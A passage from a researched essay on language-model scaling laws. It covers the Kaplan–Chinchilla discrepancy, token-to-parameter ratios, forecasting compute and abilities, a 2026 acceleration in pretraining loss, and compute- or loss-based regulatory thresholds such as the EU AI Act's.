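Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table holds a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can hold most of a small model's. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 5.7 million in total, and one with 1 billion has 1.05 billion. Kaplan's count grows 1,000-fold between these two models, while the total grows only about 180-fold. This makes the best model size appear to grow much faster with the compute budget than it does.

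To check this, Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from DeepMind's formula and restricted it to the model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used. They also trained five tiny models of up to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

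Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the more laborious route of reproducing Kaplan's result and then repairing it one step at a time, in over 900 training runs. Their starting point was higher than 0.73, because Kaplan's raw exponent had been 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size. These are their results on a large set of web pages:

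| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decrease to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the size of the smallest models by about 90 percent. Kaplan's warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Those models had to train past their best stopping point to finish warmup, so the best choice at small budgets looked like a tiny model trained on a lot of text. Using a single large batch size caused a similar problem because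 small models got only a few hundred updates.

DeepMind's proposed remedy was to match the learning rate decrease to each run. This moved the exponent by only 0.03, so it doesn't explain the disagreement, but it lowered the loss and remains good practice.

Pearce and Song attribute the gap primarily to how parameters were counted, but Porian and colleagues found that counting the last layer closes only a bit over a third of it. The account from Porian and colleagues seems more complete, since they start from Kaplan's raw result and test much larger models, with up to 901 million parameters. DeepMind was right about small models in one respect, in that all of these errors shrink as models grow, and Kaplan's runs were small enough for them to matter.

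### How reliable is the figure of 20?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts DeepMind listed for 50 models differed by up to 15.2 percent from the counts that a standard formula gives for their designs. The difference hardly matters, because the researchers refitted the law with three different versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

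They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying them all by the same number changed the best ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding the same number to all of them was more harmful, because it made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Kaplan made roughly this kind of error by leaving embeddings out of the counts.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain for compute budgets far beyond those of the original experiments. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit. Their formula also fails for extremely undertrained models, and they excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the losses were much higher than the formula predicts. The training data may also affect the exponent. Porian and colleagues report that the Chinese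 company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 on one dataset and attributed it to the quality of the text, but their own experiments on the same dataset gave 0.52.

Such disagreements are hard to settle because many researchers don't publish enough detail. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found analysis code for only 19. Only 13 of the papers involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

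The fixed-budget method, which many laboratories adopted after 2022, also introduces an error because it fits a symmetric parabola to a loss curve that is steeper on one side unless α and β are equal. The parabola's lowest point is therefore slightly off the true optimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens even with noise-free data. With Chinchilla's constants, the error is only a few percent. A bigger problem arises when researchers test sizes that aren't centered on the optimum, especially if the offset changes from one budget to the next.

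Meta's published experiments for Llama 3, a family of models from 2024, show how much this can matter. Czech and colleagues applied both methods to them and found that the parabolas called for about 60 percent more text than a direct fit of the loss formula. The cost of the mistake was modest, at 6.5 percent of the compute for the largest model, or about $1.4 million. The valley is fairly flat near the bottom, so even a large error in the split wastes little. (On DeepMind's 2022 data the waste was 37.9 percent, which fell to 12.5 percent once they had filtered out unsuitable runs.)

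Czech and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the formula directly, the method that gave DeepMind wrong estimates. For any given α and β, linear regression finds the best E, A and B, so the computer has to search only for α and β instead of all five numbers. This makes the search much less likely to stop at a wrong answer.

The formula itself may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with an interaction between model size and the amount of training text, like the one in Kaplan's work. On one large set of runs, it reports about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting larger models, but hardly any improvement for the furthest extrapolations.

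### Why developers overtrain small models

The compute-optimal size does not account for the compute needed to run the model after training, which is about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. If a model will have many users, it can be worth using more training compute to get a smaller model that performs as well.

By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to reach Chinchilla's loss. Training would take 30 percent more compute, but processing each token after training would take half as much. These savings would offset the extra training compute after the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. The formula also implies that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla with the same kind of data and training, no matter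 how much text it was trained on.

Czech and colleagues report that developers now usually overtrain small and medium models on purpose but still often train the largest ones near the compute-optimal point. Llama 3 405B, still one of the most compute-intensive open models in early 2026, had a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the 6ND rule, that is 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter, about twice Chinchilla's ratio. Some of the excess may have been unintentional. Dividing the token count by 1.6, in line with the direct fit, gives about 9.8 trillion tokens. The same budget could then train a model with about 650 billion parameters, at about 15 tokens per parameter.

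### Limited text and mixture-of-experts models

The rule of 20 assumes that a laboratory can always get more text. DeepMind's whole collection of 2.35 trillion tokens would suit a model of about 118 billion parameters with a budget of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than PaLM's budget. A developer who runs out of new text can either make the model larger than the rule suggests or train on the same text again. The formula counts a repeated token as new, and almost all of DeepMind's evidence comes from runs with little repetition. Li and colleagues describe several later formulas in which repeated text counts for less each time. Repetition might also explain DeepSeek's higher exponent. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek had reused its small dataset, which would shift the best split toward larger models.

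"Tokens per parameter" has no clear meaning for mixture-of-experts models, because each token uses only some of the parameters. Early work found that adding experts helped less as models grew, but Hoffmann and colleagues noted that those experiments used the same amount of text for every model and may have underestimated the benefit.

The best split between parameters and data can also differ a lot from Chinchilla's. For one mixture-of-experts model that handles images as well as text, Czech and colleagues cite a fit in which β is 1.91 times α. This gives an exponent of 0.66 in the formula for the best model size, so ten times the compute would call for about 4.5 times the parameters and 2.2 times the data. That is closer to Kaplan's rule than to Chinchilla's, though the fit can't separate the effect of the experts from that of the images.

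## Forecasting progress and judging risk from size, data and compute

For a few years, a language model's parameter count was a fair guide to how advanced it was, because size was what developers mainly changed. In *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared 237 notable machine-learning systems. They found that model size doubled about every 40 months from 1952 to 2018. It then doubled every four months until 2022, mainly because of language models.

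The four-month figure combines two groups of models. From 2020 on, developers released many models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but very few in between. Model size doubled every eight months below this gap but showed no clear growth among the 27 models above it. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models were not cost-effective, because going past 20 billion parameters requires extra ways of splitting a model across chips. They also suggest that researchers build the cheapest model that beats the existing ones, so GPT-3's rivals had to be very large while other models could stay small. Chinchilla appeared only a few months before the data end, too late to explain why the largest models stopped growing.

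Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, found in 2024 that the growth rate of training compute had barely changed since 2022, though the short period leaves a wide margin of error. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Range |
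|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, notable models | 1952 to 2018 | 1.2-fold | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Parameters, notable models | 2018 to 2022 | 8-fold | 7 to 11 |
| Parameters, models above 70 billion | to 2022 | 0.8-fold | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Training text, language models | from 2010 | 3.7-fold | not given |
| Compute, notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Compute, notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4-fold | 1.5 to 11.8 |
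| Compute, frontier language models | from 2020 | 5-fold | 4 to 6 |

The growth rate for text, also from Epoch AI, depends heavily on the sample. A 2022 estimate was about 1.6-fold a year. But if compute grows fivefold a year and text 3.7-fold, parameters need to grow only about 1.35-fold to make up the difference. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has a quarter fewer parameters than PaLM, but Meta trained it on 20 times as much text with 15 times the compute.

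Parameter counts also became harder to find. OpenAI did not publish one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Outsiders can still estimate a model's training compute from the chips used and the length of the training run, although Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* treats even its "confident" estimates as accurate only within a factor of three.

### Forecasting compute and forecasting ability

Epoch AI tested its trend by starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 and applying fourfold growth a year. This gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The test slightly favors the trend, because the growth rate came from data that included GPT-4. With only the data available before GPT-3, a forecaster could have chosen anything from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold growth a year, which gives 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

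Grok 4 provides a fairer test because xAI released it in July 2025, more than a year after the data behind the trend end. Its training run, the largest known to Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 gives between 4 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP for that month, so the trend held, toward the lower end of the range.

Training compute may not keep growing at this rate much longer. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, and beyond that length they stop making economic sense. Developers would then have to add chips faster to maintain the growth rate.

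Forecasts of ability were much less accurate. In August 2021, forecasters commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0 percent in December 2021, and its Chinchilla reached 67.6 percent in March 2022, passing the June 2023 forecast 15 months early.

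Some of this error came from delayed publication. DeepMind had trained Gopher in late 2020, so a model that could probably beat the forecast for June 2022 already existed when the forecasters made it. Chinchilla's score was harder to foresee. DeepMind trained it with less than twice GPT-3's compute, and nobody extrapolating from compute would have expected it to gain 24 points on GPT-3's 43.9 percent. The gain came from the division of compute between model size and training text, cleaner data and better training methods, none of which a compute trend accounts for.

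Steinhardt's July 2022 review of the first year reported an even larger forecasting error on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecast was 12.7 percent, but Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text, scored 50.3 percent.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

An average over 57 subjects changes more smoothly than the score on a single task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* describes tasks on which models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, and then improve sharply. One such task is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, but the largest PaLM model beat chance. Someone with only the Chinchilla results could reasonably have concluded that scaling would never help on this task.

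Critics of this view argue that the jump often results from how answers are scored. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 will succeed about 0.1 percent of the time. At 0.7 it succeeds 3 percent of the time, and at 0.9, 35 percent. The loss per token falls steadily, from 0.69 to 0.36 to 0.11, but on a graph of correct answers the ability seems to appear suddenly.

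*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* contains some evidence for the critics. On several tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answer as their size increased, while their accuracy stayed near chance.

Multiple-choice tests complicate forecasting further because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.35 scores a point if the other three options get 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2, but no point if one of them gets 0.4. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the model will divide probability among the wrong options, which can't be worked out from the overall loss. Even forecasts that first estimate the loss on each task vary in accuracy. For two models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, they came within two points on four benchmarks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

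The critics are probably right that most sudden jumps in ability have a gradual cause. But a program with one wrong token may not run, and someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know whether it can write a working program. Smoother measures help only if the forecaster also knows what level of loss makes a whole task possible, and there is usually no data on that before the jump. Results also depend on the prompt. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version did poorly on school mathematics until Google had it write out its steps.

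### Was text the new bottleneck?

Chinchilla led to two different expectations in 2022. One was that laboratories would soon run short of text. By the corrected formula, limited text already added more than twice as much to PaLM's loss as limited size did. The amount of text needed also grows quickly with compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with Grok 4's compute should have about 2 trillion parameters and be trained on about 41 trillion tokens, 17 times as many as DeepMind had collected for Gopher.

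The other expectation was faster progress, because the Chinchilla paper showed laboratories that had been building oversized models how to get more ability from the same compute. By the corrected formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

The worry about running out of text was reasonable but several years early, since laboratories did find more. Epoch AI reports that the largest models now use tens of trillions of words, and that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions before filtering. Filtering removes much of that text, as Microsoft and NVIDIA had found. With compute growing fivefold a year, the amount of text needed grows about 2.2-fold a year, so two more years would raise it from 41 trillion tokens to about 200 trillion.

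Neither side gave much weight to progress after pretraining. Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, improved quickly from 2024. Progress sped up on three of the four measures of ability that Epoch AI examined, seemingly because of these models. The best score on Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before.

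Progress in pretraining meanwhile seemed to stall. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little improvement in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

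If progress in pretraining did stall, the stall didn't last. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses, which he called "log-perplexity", of the company's base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI make use of an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so developers should track how good the predictor is.

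OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent. These losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97, which was measured on a different kind of text.

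In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times.

The Chinchilla law does not predict this. In the corrected formula, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^-0.178, where C is compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, this part shrinks by a quarter each year, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last. For the loss to fall faster, compute must grow faster or developers must use it more efficiently.

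The fast decline may reflect catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute at once. This would produce a flat stretch followed by a steep one without any lasting change in the pace of research. If gw is right, the flat stretch was probably a problem inside one company, so it is weak evidence that training text had run out. The fast decline should also slow once the backlog is gone, but ten months of data are not enough to tell whether it will.

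The measurement might exaggerate the change, because OpenAI's sample is small, the company has changed its tokenizer, and newer models get more training on code. The extra training on code may be less of a concern, since Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that losses on code, web text and miscellaneous writing moved closely together in 19 open models.

The loss curve Anthropic published on 4 December also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR found no matching break in two indexes of ability. Three of its researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long written answer, which benchmarks reward but a base model's loss doesn't measure. The recent acceleration in pretraining is therefore fairly well supported,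 but it doesn't follow that progress in ability has sped up sevenfold.

### Smaller models and rules based on compute

A smaller model of equal ability is easier to run and to copy. At two bytes per parameter, Gopher takes up 560 gigabytes, the memory of seven A100 chips, while Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two. An overtrained model of 35 billion parameters with Chinchilla's loss would just fit on one. More people could then run a powerful model, including people who had stolen it or removed its safeguards. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't take them back.

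A rule based on parameter count would have worked badly. A threshold of 100 billion, for example, would have covered Gopher but exempted Chinchilla, which was more capable and easier to spread. Such a threshold would also have given laboratories a reason to overtrain smaller models.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

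| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 6% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

None of the four models from 2021 and 2022 comes close to the threshold, while Llama is well over it despite having fewer parameters than PaLM or Megatron-Turing. Compute doesn't rank the models perfectly either, since Chinchilla used less compute than Megatron-Turing but mostly outperformed it.

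The main objection to compute thresholds is that better methods keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below a fixed threshold. For example, the small *TinyGSM* model beat PaLM at school mathematics, though it was probably good at little else. A fixed threshold also covers more models as budgets grow. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, and it estimated that training one cost tens of millions of dollars.

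Caputo objects that laws based on pretraining scale don't account for newer ways of improving a model, such as letting it reason for longer when it answers. The evidence that scaling had hit a wall now looks weak, but this objection doesn't depend on it. The Act deals with part of the problem. Its preamble counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data toward the total, but not the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

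Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is only a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test. The Act also lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold or move the threshold itself. These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine, but they don't justify treating a model below the threshold as safe, especially after Chinchilla.

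Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each commit not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would account for more efficient pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly increased ability but hardly changed the loss.

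Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap on loss would miss. Among the 19 open models, ability at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as ability at the open-model frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the most advanced closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A laboratory might also find ways to raise its model's loss artificially. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.
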